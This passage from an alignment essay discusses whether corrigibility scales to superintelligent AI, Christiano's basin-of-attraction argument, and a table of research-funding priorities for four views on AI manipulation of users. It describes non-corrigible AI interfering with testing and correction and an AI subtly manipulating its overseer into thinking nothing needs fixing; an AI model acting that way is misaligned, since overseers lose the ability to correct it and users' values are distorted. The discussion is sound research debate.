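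Even if corrigibility works for the next few generations of AI, it may not work indefinitely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on the same post that he didn't expect it to scale to vastly superintelligent systems. He thought people would have to work out how to give an AI the right values before then. Max Harms, who wants to train an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, has a similar doubt. His approach relies on wise oversight, and he notes that a preschooler couldn't properly check his plans even if he sincerely wanted to let the child correct his mistakes. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* quotes this comparison but disputes that the approach would break down.

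A commenter in the online discussion *any corrigibility naysayers outside of miri* went further than Habryka. They guessed that only an aligned superintelligence could build a corrigible one, which would make corrigibility almost useless as a target. If so, working out human values comes first, and there is no easier intermediate step.

Christiano was hopeful because he thought developers needn't get corrigibility exactly right. He argued that an AI that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately still knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it will help to improve it. He compared this to a basin of attraction, in which anything that starts close enough moves towards the same point. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* rejects this view. It argues that corrigibility is needed because ordinary engineering involves testing a system,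 working out what is wrong and designing a fix, and an AI that isn't corrigible generally has incentives to interfere with that process.

The basin argument applies less well to manipulation. If an AI is slightly too slow, its overseer will notice and ask for an improvement, but an AI that is slightly too willing to influence its overseer may lead them to think that nothing needs fixing. This kind of error is less likely to be corrected than others, so developers have more reason to get this part of the design right early.

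Supporters of corrigibility can also treat it as a temporary measure: people could build a correctable AI first, then use it to help work out what they value. A critic replied that if philosophy has made little progress by the time AI reaches human level, AI may speed up technology much more than it speeds up philosophy. Building the correctable AI first would still make sense if it gave people time to work out their values, but not if it led to a more powerful system sooner.

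### What each position implies for funding

The four positions lead to different priorities, but each could change in response to evidence from long-term studies of people who use AI assistants or from conceptual work.

| Position | What to fund first | What can wait | What finding would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation is a distinct problem | Limits on methods of influence, detection of hidden aims, training that removes influence incentives | A full account of what people want | Assistants that pass every test of method still change users in ways the users had earlier rejected |
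| Manipulation is a minor part of determining values | Getting AI to try to do what people want, to learn what that is, and to defer when unsure | Separate work on defining manipulation | Assistants that share their users' aims by every available test still distort their values over months |
| Determining values subsumes manipulation | An account of values that includes how people want others to influence them | A general definition of manipulation, though not bans on obvious lies | A definition that uses no information about values correctly sorts cases such as Bob, Diana and the slanted briefing |
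| What people want is unsettled until improper influence is excluded | Tests of legitimate change, and records of what people wanted before they relied heavily on AI | Training on feedback from heavily influenced users | People reach the same considered views whether or not an AI has influenced them |
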